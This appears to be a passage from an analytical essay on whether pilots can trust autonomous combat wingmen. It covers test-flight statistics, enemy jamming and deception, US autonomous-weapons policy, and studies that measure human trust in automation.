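Suppose, again with invented figures, that the software fails on 1% of clear patrols and 20% of jammed ones. With ten jammed flights out of sixty, its average failure rate in the tests is about 4.2%, and the testers have roughly a 6.5% chance of seeing no failures. If the enemy then discovers that jamming works and jams every patrol, the failure rate rises to 20% without any change in the software. The 4.9% bound was correct, but only for the testers' mix of clear and jammed flights.

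An enemy could also exploit software that works as designed. An attacker who had seen wingmen avoid radars could switch on a cheap transmitter at the western edge of the northern box, wait for the aircraft to move east, and come through the west. The wingman would be doing what it had done in every test, and the consistency that helped the pilot trust it would also help the attacker plan.

The assumption that failures are independent does not hold either. If four wingmen each had an independent 5% chance of failing on a patrol, all four would fail together about once in 160,000 patrols. But if they share software and the enemy finds a signal that deceives it, all four may fail on the same patrol. The risk grows with the fleet, and the Air Force plans to have 500 combat-ready CCAs by 2032, according to ExecutiveGov. Human pilots also share training and can fall for the same trick, but they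 vary more and can warn each other by radio.

An enemy may also save a trick for an important day, so a quiet year of patrols is weak evidence that no trick exists.

US policy on autonomous weapons has covered these dangers since 2012. The 2012 policy, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), listed possible causes of failure including jamming, decoys, cyber attacks and spoofing (sending false signals), as well as coding errors and unanticipated battlefield situations. The Department of Defense's 2023 revision, *DoDD 3000.09*, requires testing, training and doctrine to provide "sufficient confidence" that weapons will function as anticipated against "adaptive adversaries" taking realistic countermeasures. Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security, notes that the earlier text said "ensure" and calls the new requirement softer.

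The softer wording seems more honest, since no number of test flights could ensure success against a countermeasure that nobody has thought of. But it gives a lot of discretion to whoever decides what is sufficient. Human Rights Watch (2023) also objects that officials can waive the directive's senior reviews "in cases of urgent military need". Urgent need is likely to arise in wartime, when conditions may differ most from those in the tests.

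Testers could approximate combat more closely by having a team play the enemy and change its methods after every flight. The simple bound wouldn't apply because conditions would change between flights, but the results would still be more useful to the pilot than sixty flights against a jammer that always behaves the same way.

### Lost links and new software

Search explains that when a traditional uncrewed aircraft loses contact with its pilot, it follows a fixed set of actions that people approved beforehand. Software that doesn't follow a script might do something else. If a pilot lost contact with an autonomous wingman, she would lose both its messages and her ability to override it, so she couldn't see or correct unexpected behavior.

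Fixed rules also cause problems in combat. The 2023 directive requires a weapon that can't complete an engagement within its limits to end it or get further input from an operator. With the link down, the weapon can only end the engagement. That is a sensible default for a missile shot, but a wingman that goes home when it loses contact leaves the north open. A civilian survey drone can usually abandon its task and land without anyone being hurt, but abandoning the task over the valley is also a failure.

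New software makes past experience less useful, even without jamming. On 6 April 2026, a prototype of the Vengeance crashed shortly after take-off, injuring nobody. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an autopilot that miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The company changed the software before resuming flights in May. Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* reports that the autopilot was new and had been developed for the prototype. We can therefore learn little from the crash about tactical decisions.

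According to Breaking Defense, Colonel Timothy Helfrich of the Air Force told reporters that the response to the crash supported accepting "acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk". He has a point, because losing an aircraft over the California desert is much better than discovering the fault above an infantry company. But after the repair, the pilot must either ignore the old flights, which leaves her with hardly any record to go on, or count them and assume that the repair didn't break anything else. Search warns that even software with "ten thousand years of perfect training data" would make an error if its latest update contained a bug.

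Suppliers build to a common architecture, so a familiar aircraft may run another company's software. A pilot who has flown with many Vengeances may know how the aircraft turns and climbs but not how a new supplier's software chooses a patrol track.

Engineers can rerun old test cases on each new version without starting from scratch. ARLIS also recommends testing throughout a system's life, particularly if it keeps learning in service. A wingman that learned from every patrol would be slightly different on the next one, so no fixed version would build up a record.

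### Failures that nobody notices

Even a pilot with long experience of one version of the wingman may have noticed few of its mistakes. Suppose an enemy radar switches on during one patrol in ten, the wingman always responds by leaving a gap, and an attacker uses one gap in twenty. The pilot would fly 200 patrols, on average, before a gap hurt anybody. Unless someone examines the flight logs, she may remember nearly all of those patrols as successes.

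Combat can also destroy the evidence. If an autonomous wingman disappears over enemy territory, its squadron may never find out whether the software made a bad choice or the enemy had a better missile. In the worst case, the pilot who saw the mistake is also killed.

In *Technology Trust*, a paper for the Naval Postgraduate School, Anderson and Mun (2021) say that building trust through experience is expensive and risky, and that the data is often lost or never collected. They interviewed a small group of serving troops and veterans who had used equipment that could badly hurt them if it failed. These users wanted hands-on experience with a device and gave their team's opinion of it equal weight. They also preferred older, simpler equipment. Some had been seriously injured when technology failed, which Anderson and Mun note may have biased their answers.

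Preferring older equipment can be sensible if it has already survived a war. But a squadron's opinion of its equipment mixes experience from different versions and conditions, and it leaves out what pilots who were killed would have reported. A new pilot who hears that "the wingmen are solid" can't tell how many of the flights behind that opinion resembled the ones she will fly.

### The turn that a test pilot overrode

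Search's flight tests began with a much simpler task than the northern patrol. On its first live flight of one of these aircraft, the autonomy software had to hold an altitude and airspeed and work out which way to turn to stay inside a defined area on the map. He says a human or an ordinary autopilot would have found this easy.

The aircraft made what Search calls an inappropriate turn. He intervened with a heading the team had planned beforehand, because another unexpected turn might have caused a mid-air collision. He had an expert on call, as the team always did under these test conditions. A pilot over the valley would probably have neither the expert nor the time.

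The episode shows how much a test record depends on what testers count. No collision happened, so the flight would count as a success in a tally of accidents. Yet its safety depended partly on Search, and nobody knows what the software would have done without him. Suppose pilots had intervened on three of the sixty invented flights. The upper bound would still be 4.9% if testers counted only accidents, but about 12.4% if they also counted each intervention as a failure.

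Counting every intervention could be too harsh, though, because a pilot may override a good move that she doesn't understand. Search thinks this mistake will be common. Test pilots learn to stop a machine when it surprises them, and he argues that this habit will waste much of what the Air Force is paying for. Mission software is useful because it can find solutions its operator hasn't thought of, so correct behaviour can be unexpected.

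In his example, which is close to the patrol case, one corner of a patrol area becomes unavailable. A human pilot would adjust the route slightly, but the software might cut across the corner because that lets it cover more ground. An operator who assumes that unexpected behavior is a fault would send it back to the boundary and get worse coverage.

This example is hypothetical, and the turn Search actually describes was bad. His article is therefore better evidence that surprises need to be stopped than that they are often clever. He may well have seen good surprises too, but he doesn't describe any.

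### Can a pilot trust what she can't predict?

Search's argument conflicts with some definitions of trust. Blatt treats trust as a bet that someone or something will act predictably and in the trustor's favour. Fitzgerald, Morris and colleagues (2024), in *Building Trust in Human-Machine Teaming for Autonomous Space Sensing*, adapted the 1995 model's idea of integrity for software that schedules telescopes for the US Space Force, asking whether the technology's performance is "consistent with human expectations". They also cite a 2023 study in which people trusted an AI system less after it did something unexpected. Heather Penney of the Mitchell Institute, an aerospace research group, argues that CCAs must do what is both needed and expected, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Mitchell Paper Urges USAF to Involve Operators Early*.

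Taken literally, these standards would count even a brilliant move against the wingman if the pilot didn't expect it. But the pilot may need to predict only the limits of the wingman's behaviour, as in Roff and Danks's argument. A shortcut across a closed corner can stay within those limits, so Search is right that unexpected movements needn't reduce her trust.

An operator often has to respond to an autonomous wingman's action before she can see the result. If the wingman turns east, her display doesn't show whether it detected something she missed or was fooled by a decoy.

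Suppose that in peacetime exercises the wingman makes a good surprising move on 10% of patrols and a bad one on 5%. When it surprises the pilot, the chance that the move is bad is 5/15, or about 33%. If enemy deception in combat raises bad surprises to 20% of patrols while good ones stay at 10%, that chance rises to 20/30, or about 67%. A pilot who learned in exercises to let surprising moves proceed would be wrong to keep doing so, even though neither she nor the software had changed.

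Search wants a manual for supervising such software on any aircraft. It would grade tasks by how hard they are for the software, and simulators would give operators a "heatmap" of how reliably the software performs each one. He also wants operators to judge how far training conditions hold in live combat, which is essential because an enemy will try to change which tasks the software performs unreliably. He admits that the probabilities will be hard to work out. In the patrol case, a briefing like the second officer's might help more, because the pilot could check the wingman's stated reason against her own sensors.

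### Is combat different in kind?

Someone might conclude that combat is so different from civilian work that trust earned there is worthless. A rough comparison with three dangerous civilian fields suggests otherwise:

| Feature | Civil aviation | Surgery | Emergency response | Combat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes can kill | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| People have only seconds to act | Sometimes | Sometimes | Often | Often |
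| Conditions are hard to rehearse | Sometimes | Sometimes | Often | Often |
| Communications fail | Rarely | Rarely | Sometimes | Often, because the enemy attacks them |
| Someone is trying to cause failure | Rarely | Almost never | Sometimes | Nearly always |
| Investigators can study failures | Usually | Usually | Usually | Sometimes |

The strongest argument that operational trust differs in kind from trust in other technology is that an enemy adapts. Firefighters also face danger, but fires don't adapt to their equipment. Civil aviation can learn from tens of millions of flights a year partly because the weather doesn't change in response to what people learn. In combat, a system's record of success can give the enemy a reason to look for a new way to attack.

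Civilians also face opponents, however. Airliners near war zones have encountered false satellite-navigation signals, and police officers face armed suspects who watch them. Banks have the closest equivalent to a military opponent, because criminals constantly probe their fraud-detection software and change their methods when it catches them.

Much of a combat patrol also has nothing to do with the enemy. The autopilot that miscalculated its aircraft's weight would have made the same error in peacetime or war. If the wingman's flight-control software had completed 10,000 civilian survey flights without a failure, the same formula would put the upper bound on its failure rate in those conditions at about 0.03%. That is good evidence that the aircraft will stay in the air on an ordinary day. But it wouldn't reduce the 26% bound for patrolling under jamming, so the pilot could trust the aircraft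 to fly and still have little reason to trust it to patrol the north.

The difference can therefore be a matter of how often an enemy controls the conditions. Let a be the share of patrols that the enemy jams. With the invented failure rates of 1% and 20%, the overall failure rate is:

(1 − a) × 1% + a × 20%

The wingman's failure rate is 1% if nobody jams it, about 1.2% if someone jams one patrol in a hundred, 4.2% with the testers' mix of jammed and unjammed patrols, and 20% if the enemy jams every patrol. A peaceful border patrol, a flight near another country's war and a full-scale invasion would involve different amounts of jamming, and old evidence would gradually lose value from one to the next.

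The formula treats the 20% as fixed, which makes the software look better than it is, because a capable enemy will keep trying to raise that figure. Fraudsters do the same to banks, which keep their software usable by constantly looking for new kinds of failure and updating it. But a bank that misses a new trick usually loses money and can study the transaction the next morning. The squadron may lose a company of infantry, along with the wingman's logs it would need to work out what went wrong.

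## Do trust measures capture what the definitions describe?

To find out whether sixty clean flights have made pilots trust an autonomous wingman more, researchers have to measure their trust before and after. They can ask the pilots, watch whether the pilots accept or check the wingman's suggestions, or record physiological signals such as heart rate. OPTIMA's organisers wanted trust to be measurable, and many measures already exist. Razin and Alexander (2024), in *Developing AI Trust*, count more than 60 surveys of people's trust in automation, robots and computers, and warn that their reliability and validity vary widely. But few measures of any kind record willingness to be vulnerable, which is how Mayer and colleagues defined trust in 1995.

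### What people rate in a questionnaire

The Checklist for Trust between People and Automation, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000, is a widely used questionnaire. People rate each of its 12 statements from 1 to 7. Some statements express distrust, for example that the system is deceptive or that the respondent is wary of it. Others are favourable, for example that the system is dependable or that the respondent can trust it.

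The Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST), which Wojton, Porter and colleagues published in 2020, is shorter. Four of its nine statements concern respondents' understanding of the system, including its limitations. The other five concern performance, such as whether the system performs consistently and whether respondents feel comfortable relying on its information.

Most of these statements are about beliefs. A pilot could agree that the wingman is dependable and not at all deceptive but still refuse to look away from it over the valley, because ordinary dependability isn't enough when the infantry's lives are at risk. She might also score high on understanding because she knows exactly when the wingman leaves gaps, and refuse to delegate to it for the same reason.

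The statement about feeling comfortable comes closest to measuring willingness, but it doesn't specify what the respondent would lose if the information were wrong, or whether she could check it first. The statement that she can trust the system is vaguer still, because she has to decide what "trust" means.

Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues similarly argue in *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments* (2023) that questionnaires such as the checklist mainly capture perceived trustworthiness, whereas people's behaviour also depends on outside factors, including how much risk they perceive.

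Pilots may also distort their answers. *Improving Measurement of Trust Dynamics in Human-Agent Teams* (Ficke, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) lists social desirability, the wish to give an answer others will approve of, among the limits of self-report. If a commander is known to favour the wingman, some of his pilots will probably overstate their trust in it unless their answers are anonymous.

Researchers have also tested whether scores change when trust changes. *Sensitivity of Trust Scales in the Face of Errors* compares two established questionnaires with a single question, using a scenario in which a robot helps to sort COVID-19 patients. All three were equally sensitive to changes in trust. The single question is more convenient for use with pilots in flight, because it takes much less time to answer than a twelve-item questionnaire.

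Most existing surveys measure trust either in people or in automation. *Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) evaluates such surveys for use in teams that include both, because they may miss what is particular to those teams.

But a scale can be sensitive without measuring willingness. If the wingman starts leaving gaps, the pilot will think it less reliable, and her score will fall even on a scale that measures only that opinion. To show that a scale measures willingness, researchers would have to change what she stands to lose while keeping the wingman's performance the same.

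### A questionnaire written for soldiers

The Pentagon set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) in 2023 to develop ways of assuring that AI systems are trustworthy, with an emphasis on how people work with them. As part of this effort, an Army laboratory studied soldiers' trust in armed robots. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe its work with 114 soldiers, most of them infantry, in six settings:

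| Setting | Soldiers | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Table-top exercise | 13 | Planned two missions without robots, then with those expected by 2030 and by 2040 |
| Drone demonstrations | 10 | Handled four kinds of drone, watched live fire and heard explanations of failures |
| Virtual environment | 26 | Used a simulated armed drone and a simulated armed four-legged robot |
| Force-on-force exercises | 18 | Tried out systems in mock battles over three weeks |
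| Engineering event | 23 | Used a four-legged robot and AI planning software in platoon exercises |
| Live-fire event | 24 | Dropped training rounds from a drone (18 soldiers) or practised with an armed four-legged robot (6) |

The laboratory thought the general questionnaires missed what is distinctive about trusting a weapon in battle, so it wrote a new one with advice from experts at the US Military Academy at West Point. Soldiers compared AI with a "battle buddy" at tasks such as staying concealed, avoiding friendly fire and covering a flank. They also considered whether the AI would carry out orders to kill without being micromanaged. The questionnaire used 1-to-5 ratings, true-or-false questions and short written answers.

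These topics are closer to the definition than most of the checklist is. Covering a flank is roughly what the wingman does for the infantry in the valley, so the soldier has a specific task and loss in mind. The reference to micromanagement resembles the 1995 definition's clause about willingness to depend on someone without monitoring them. The comparison with a buddy is less helpful because, like the survey of ground controllers, it measures preference rather than willingness.

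Mezzacappa and colleagues then ran a factor analysis, which groups questions that people tend to answer in similar ways. Their sample was small for this method, with 67 soldiers across the virtual environment, the force-on-force exercises and the engineering event. One group, or factor, concerned whether the device worked and followed the mission plan, another concerned negligence or danger, and a third compared the device with a soldier. The fourth made little sense because its questions were favourable statements about trust but related negatively to the factor.

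Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that this version of the questionnaire "may not be a clear measure of trust", perhaps partly because some questions were confusing or asked two things at once. They plan to improve it.

The paper mainly describes methods and contains no trust scores, and in 2025 the laboratory was still collecting and analysing data. Equipment failures may provide some of the most interesting evidence. The drone trial ended when all three drones had broken, and because the four-legged robot malfunctioned, only four of its six soldiers could adjust the weapon's aim and finish a round of practice. The soldiers filled in trust questionnaires before training, after training and after using the devices, so their answers might show how they reacted to real breakdowns.

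Researchers also spent a month with soldiers before, during and after force-on-force exercises. They used body cameras and microphones to record the soldiers planning, carrying out and reviewing missions. Such recordings could show whether a soldier keeps checking a robot that he rates highly. Researchers would still have to interpret them carefully, since he might check it because his sergeant told him to.

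### High gunnery scores and low trust

In 2020, a platoon at Fort Carson in Colorado tested armed robotic vehicles that soldiers controlled from inside modified armoured vehicles. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) reports gunnery scores for four robotic-vehicle crews. Each crew faced seven engagements, each scored out of 100, and needed 70 points to qualify in an engagement. Three crews scored 600, 684 and 685 in total, while the least experienced crew scored 299. The crews qualified in 23 of the 28 engagements.

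The researchers gave the soldiers three questionnaires about the equipment. On the first, the soldiers used a scale from 0 to 100 to rate cameras and other aids for seeing their surroundings. The robotic vehicles' operators gave these aids an average trust rating of 25.9, and the gunners gave them 50.6. On the second, the soldiers rated the robotic vehicle itself from 1 to 7. Operators rated its trustworthiness 1.57 and gunners rated it 3.50, both below the neutral score of 4. The third had thirteen questions about operating the vehicle and its technology during live fire, and average ratings for different roles ranged from 2.15 to 3.34 out of 5.

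There were only eight operators and gunners, and individual ratings varied widely, so the gap between the two roles could be due to chance. The low scores are more convincing because the soldiers also said they worried about safety and reliability, and they chose to do many tasks manually even after substantial training. Technical problems and a limit on the vehicle's speed in autonomous mode gave them further reasons to avoid that mode.

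A crew that does the work by hand can shoot well without depending much on the autonomy, so an evaluator who looked only at the gunnery scores might have mistaken three crews' good shooting for trust in the vehicles. Similarly, a pilot might protect the infantry by watching the northern box herself while the wingman flies in it.

The gunners also disliked the software that drove the vehicle, although they hadn't used it to control the vehicle themselves. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the operators may have influenced them. If so, the gunners' ratings reflected beliefs they had picked up from others, and two low scores from one crew are not two independent pieces of evidence. The ratings still have some value, because a gunner who relies on the operator's judgement may have little else to go on.

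All three questionnaires concerned equipment, so they didn't directly measure trust within the crew. Brewer and colleagues looked for signs of teamwork in transcripts of four gunnery runs. Words about perception, such as "look" and "heard", made up about 6–8% of what crews said in most runs and about 4% in the lowest-scoring run, compared with roughly 2.7% in ordinary language. Brewer and colleagues propose that such words could indicate how well a team is working, and perhaps how much its members trust one another. But four runs are too few to rule out the simpler explanation that crews who see more targets talk more about seeing them.

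### Accepting, checking and rejecting

Hartzler and colleagues tried to close the gap between what people report and what they do by collecting both at the same moment. Their 28 participants supervised drones in a simulated response to a tornado in Houston. In each mission, they had to find 20 survivors and deliver water, food or medical supplies. Eleven participants had served in the armed forces, and five had experience as drone pilots or sensor operators.

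Each participant flew four missions of 12 minutes, two with four drones and two with eight over a larger area. The software recommended routes, alternating every three minutes between good ones and poor ones that might send a drone outside the search area or through smoke. Participants didn't know that the quality would vary.

They rated their trust in the recommendations from 1 to 5 by pressing keys, whenever it changed or a prompt appeared. Hartzler and colleagues compared the latest rating with what participants did next:

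- **Compliance** meant accepting a recommendation without reading it, which they took as a sign of high trust.
- **Verification** meant reading it before deciding, a sign of moderately low trust.
- **Rejection** meant dismissing it unread, a sign of very low trust.

Participants complied more often when they had reported higher trust, and the association was statistically significant but modest. In the first period of a mission, they also rated their trust higher when the recommendations were good (2.98 on average) than when they were poor (2.66).

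However, participants read about 81% of the 841 sets of recommendations before deciding. They rejected 96 sets unread and accepted only 23 unread, fewer than one per participant over four missions. Accepting a set unread most resembles a pilot looking away from the northern box, so the experiment provides very little evidence about that behaviour. Hartzler and colleagues think participants checked so often because they weren't busy enough, in which case frequent checking may show only that they had time for it.

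Rejection is also ambiguous. The software planned each route from the drone's current position and didn't update it as the drone flew on, so a participant who accepted late would see the drone turn back to its old position before starting the new route. Someone who dismissed an old recommendation unread might have been sensibly avoiding this detour. Others may have rejected advice they thought was fairly good because they had more confidence in their own plan.

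Participants often ignored the rating prompts until a researcher reminded them aloud, so some trust ratings may have been out of date. Hartzler and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between trust ratings and performance. They suggest that future experiments raise the consequences of failure and ask participants how much risk they perceive. Losing a simulated survivor hardly makes a participant vulnerable, so both changes would bring the experiment closer to the 1995 definition.

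### The same rating in a fighter cockpit

*Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) used trust ratings in a task much more like the pilot's. Half of the 28 participants were experienced military pilots and half had little or no flying experience. They sat in an F-16 simulator and used a tablet to direct four CCAs against enemy air defences. Each mission had five radar contacts, and participants had to attack the real targets and ignore the decoys.

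The software combined sensor data from the aircraft into a score for each contact, and a score above 80% counted as a recommendation to attack. In some missions the scores were misleading. Participants could look at each aircraft's data separately, much as the pilot could check the wingman's track. In some missions they also had to avoid hostile fishing boats, a task meant to keep them busier.

Trust ratings averaged 3.82 out of 5 in missions where the software performed well, at least at first, and 2.37 in the others. The ratings also correlated fairly well (r = 0.59) with scores on an adapted version of a longer questionnaire that participants completed after each mission. The paper's text and mission table differ on which missions had accurate software, but the ratings fit the text.

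These results show that the rating changes with participants' experience of the software's accuracy, but a belief about the software would change in the same way. Participants received feedback after each decision on whether they had been right, and the main analysis gave more weight to ratings they entered soon after that feedback. Someone who had just learned that the software mistook a decoy for a missile launcher would naturally lower the rating, whether "trust" meant an opinion of the software or a willingness to risk something on it.

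The rating did not correlate significantly with how accurately participants identified contacts or how often they followed recommendations. The longer questionnaire correlated with both, at 0.41 and 0.48. The paper's discussion describes both measures as related to performance, but the results don't support this for the rating. The questionnaire's correlations are also hard to interpret because participants filled it in after the mission, when good software would have both made them more accurate and improved their opinion of it.

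### When scores don't predict use

In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) found an even wider gap between what 17 US Army aviators reported and what they did. The aviators tracked a target, managed resources, monitored systems and handled communications, all at the same time on a computer. They could hand any of these tasks to automation that was either 70% or 90% reliable. After each of four five-minute trials, they completed Jian and colleagues' checklist.

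Ranes and colleagues recorded how long each aviator left the automation on, which they called reliance. They also distinguished delegation, switching it on unprompted, from compliance, switching it on after a prompt. The distinction is useful because delegation is closer than compliance to a pilot's own decision to leave the north to her wingman.

Checklist scores didn't significantly predict any of the three. Delegation depended on the task. The aviators delegated resource management in 59 of 68 trials but communications in only 25. They were more likely to comply with a prompt when they reported a higher workload. The automation's reliability did not significantly affect how much they used it.

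With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest link between trust and use. Still, the checklist clearly wasn't a good stand-in for behaviour. Ranes and colleagues call this a gap between belief and behaviour and want trust measures that "capture behavior rather than belief". It would be a mistake to define trust as behaviour, though, because the compliance results suggest that people also accept help when they are overloaded.

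It seems better to record trust and reliance separately. *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation* (Wojton, Vickers and colleagues, 2021) separates them in a framework for military testers, with trust listed among a person's judgements and attitudes and reliance under performance. A tester who used it could report that pilots rely heavily on the wingman but have a low opinion of it, which would be a useful warning.

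### Heart rate and gaze

Physiological signals are attractive because the pilot doesn't have to answer questions, but they are the hardest measures to connect to any definition of trust. Ranes and colleagues recorded heart activity and eye movements but left them out of their analysis of trust. They argued that the signals suitable for use in flight reflect physiological arousal, which corresponds better to stress than to trust.

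Scielzo and Lin planned to use several signals from a wristband, but they lost much of the data, partly because the simulator's metal shell blocked the wireless connection. The only usable data were noisy heart-rate readings from the pilots. They compared heart rate in the 30 seconds before and after each report on a pilot's decision with heart rate during the rest of the mission. The difference was statistically significant but tiny compared with the normal variation in heart rate. Even a large difference might only have meant that pilots get excited when they learn whether they have hit the target.

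The pilot's heart might race because enemy fighters are approaching, because she distrusts the wingman, or because she is pulling a hard turn. A researcher would need to know the cause before treating her heart rate as evidence of trust.

Gaze is more promising because it shows what a person is monitoring. If the pilot doesn't look at the northern box for five minutes, she has left it to the wingman, which a flight record alone wouldn't reveal. But gaze is still a measure of behaviour, and she may have looked away because the fighters needed all her attention.

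Scielzo and Lin cite a 2024 study that combined operators' gaze with trust ratings from Hartzler and colleagues' experiment to build a model that classifies trust. They hope such models will let a cockpit display adapt when a pilot trusts the software too much or too little. However, a model trained on ratings learns only to predict ratings. If the ratings record a belief about accuracy, the display will adapt to that belief, and it may not help a pilot who believes the wingman is accurate but isn't willing to risk the infantry on it.

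| Measure | Belief | Willingness | Reliance | Workload or stress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jian and colleagues' checklist | Yes, mainly | Only loosely | No | No |
| TOAST | Yes, mainly | Partly, in the statement about comfort | No | No |
| CaTE's soldier questionnaire | Yes | Partly, through specific battle tasks | No | No |
| Real-time rating | Probably | Depends on what people mean by "trust" | No | No |
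| Accepting advice unread | Indirectly | Only if people can afford to check and are free to refuse | Yes | Affected by workload |
| Heart rate | No | No | No | Yes |
| Gaze | Indirectly | Indirectly | Yes, by showing who is monitoring what | Affected by workload |

Razin and Alexander recommend combining surveys with behavioural and physiological measures to find out whether people consciously trust a system and whether they act as if they do. Combining them is useful because each kind of measure can expose errors in another, but the combination can still miss willingness if none of the measures captures it.

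### High reliance, low willingness

Suppose a pilot's commander has ordered her to use the wingman, and enemy fighters keep approaching from the east. Over twenty patrols, she leaves the northern box to the wingman 95% of the time. It proposes twenty changes to its track, and she accepts eighteen without reading them. Most behavioural measures would class her as very trusting.

After the last patrol, a researcher interviews her in private. He asks her to imagine the same wingman on a day with no order to use it and no fighters, when she could easily watch the north herself. He asks how much she would risk by leaving the box to the wingman for five minutes without checking. She says she would risk losing the wingman, but not anybody's life.

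| Measure | Invented result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Time the wingman holds the north | 95% | She is under orders, and the fighters need her attention |
| Changes accepted unread | 18 of 20 | She has no time to read them |
| Average checklist score | 4.5 out of 7 | She thinks the software is fairly dependable |
| Heart rate | High | The fighters may kill her |
| Largest loss she would freely risk | One uncrewed aircraft | She isn't willing to stake lives on the software |

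Her reliance is high because the order and the fighters mean that refusing would have severe consequences. Her willingness is low for a patrol with infantry below. Only the last measure captures this low willingness, because the researcher removed the pressure and asked about a definite loss.

Conversely, a pilot can trust the wingman completely but not use it because giving it orders takes too long.

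### What a study would have to vary

To measure trust as willingness to be vulnerable, a study would have to vary what participants can lose, what alternatives they have, and whether they are free to refuse. It would also have to keep the software the same, so that a change in its performance couldn't explain the results.

Varying the stakes would give each pilot a limit, much like the credit limit suggested earlier. In the earlier formula, a successful patrol is worth G, watching the north herself is worth A, and p is her estimate of the wingman's chance of success. Solving for the loss gives the most she should be prepared to risk:

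L = (pG − A) / (1 − p)

Suppose a success is worth 10 points, the alternative to delegating is worth 2, and two pilots both put the wingman's chance of success at 0.95. The formula gives a limit of (9.5 − 2) / 0.05, or 150 points. If one pilot keeps delegating until the possible loss reaches 150 and the other stops at 40, they would get the same score on a questionnaire about reliability but differ greatly in their willingness to delegate.

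The second pilot might be more cautious about everything. Researchers could check by offering her the same choices with a human wingman who had the same chance of success. If she would risk 100 points on the human but only 40 on the software, the difference would be at least partly due to the software. If she stopped at 40 for both, her limit would probably reflect her general caution more than her view of the software.

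Researchers would then vary the alternative, as in the simulator test with enemy fighters in the east. That test could also check the measures. If a measure rose when the fighters appeared, but the pilots expected no more of the wingman than before, it would be a poor measure of trust.

Finally, they would order a random half of the pilots to use the wingman and let the other half choose. The difference in use between the two groups would show the effect of the order. An eye tracker could help show whether pilots who obeyed had left the north to the wingman or were still watching it closely.

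None of the studies described here varies all three. Hartzler and colleagues and Scielzo and Lin varied the quality of the advice and how busy people were, while Ranes and colleagues varied reliability and the order in which tasks became harder. The Fort Carson trials were an early test of equipment and didn't systematically change what soldiers could lose. CaTE's settings ranged from a table-top exercise to live fire, but the soldiers, tasks and machines changed along with the danger. The earlier survey of ground controllers varied the danger, but only in hypothetical situations, and it asked the controllers which aircraft they preferred.

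Researchers can't ethically put an infantry company at risk to see what a pilot will do. They could use smaller real losses, such as part of her participation fee, and carry out one of her choices at random so that she has a reason to answer honestly. This would measure her willingness directly, but only for losses she could afford. She might still refuse to risk the infantry on the wingman even if she would risk a week's pay.
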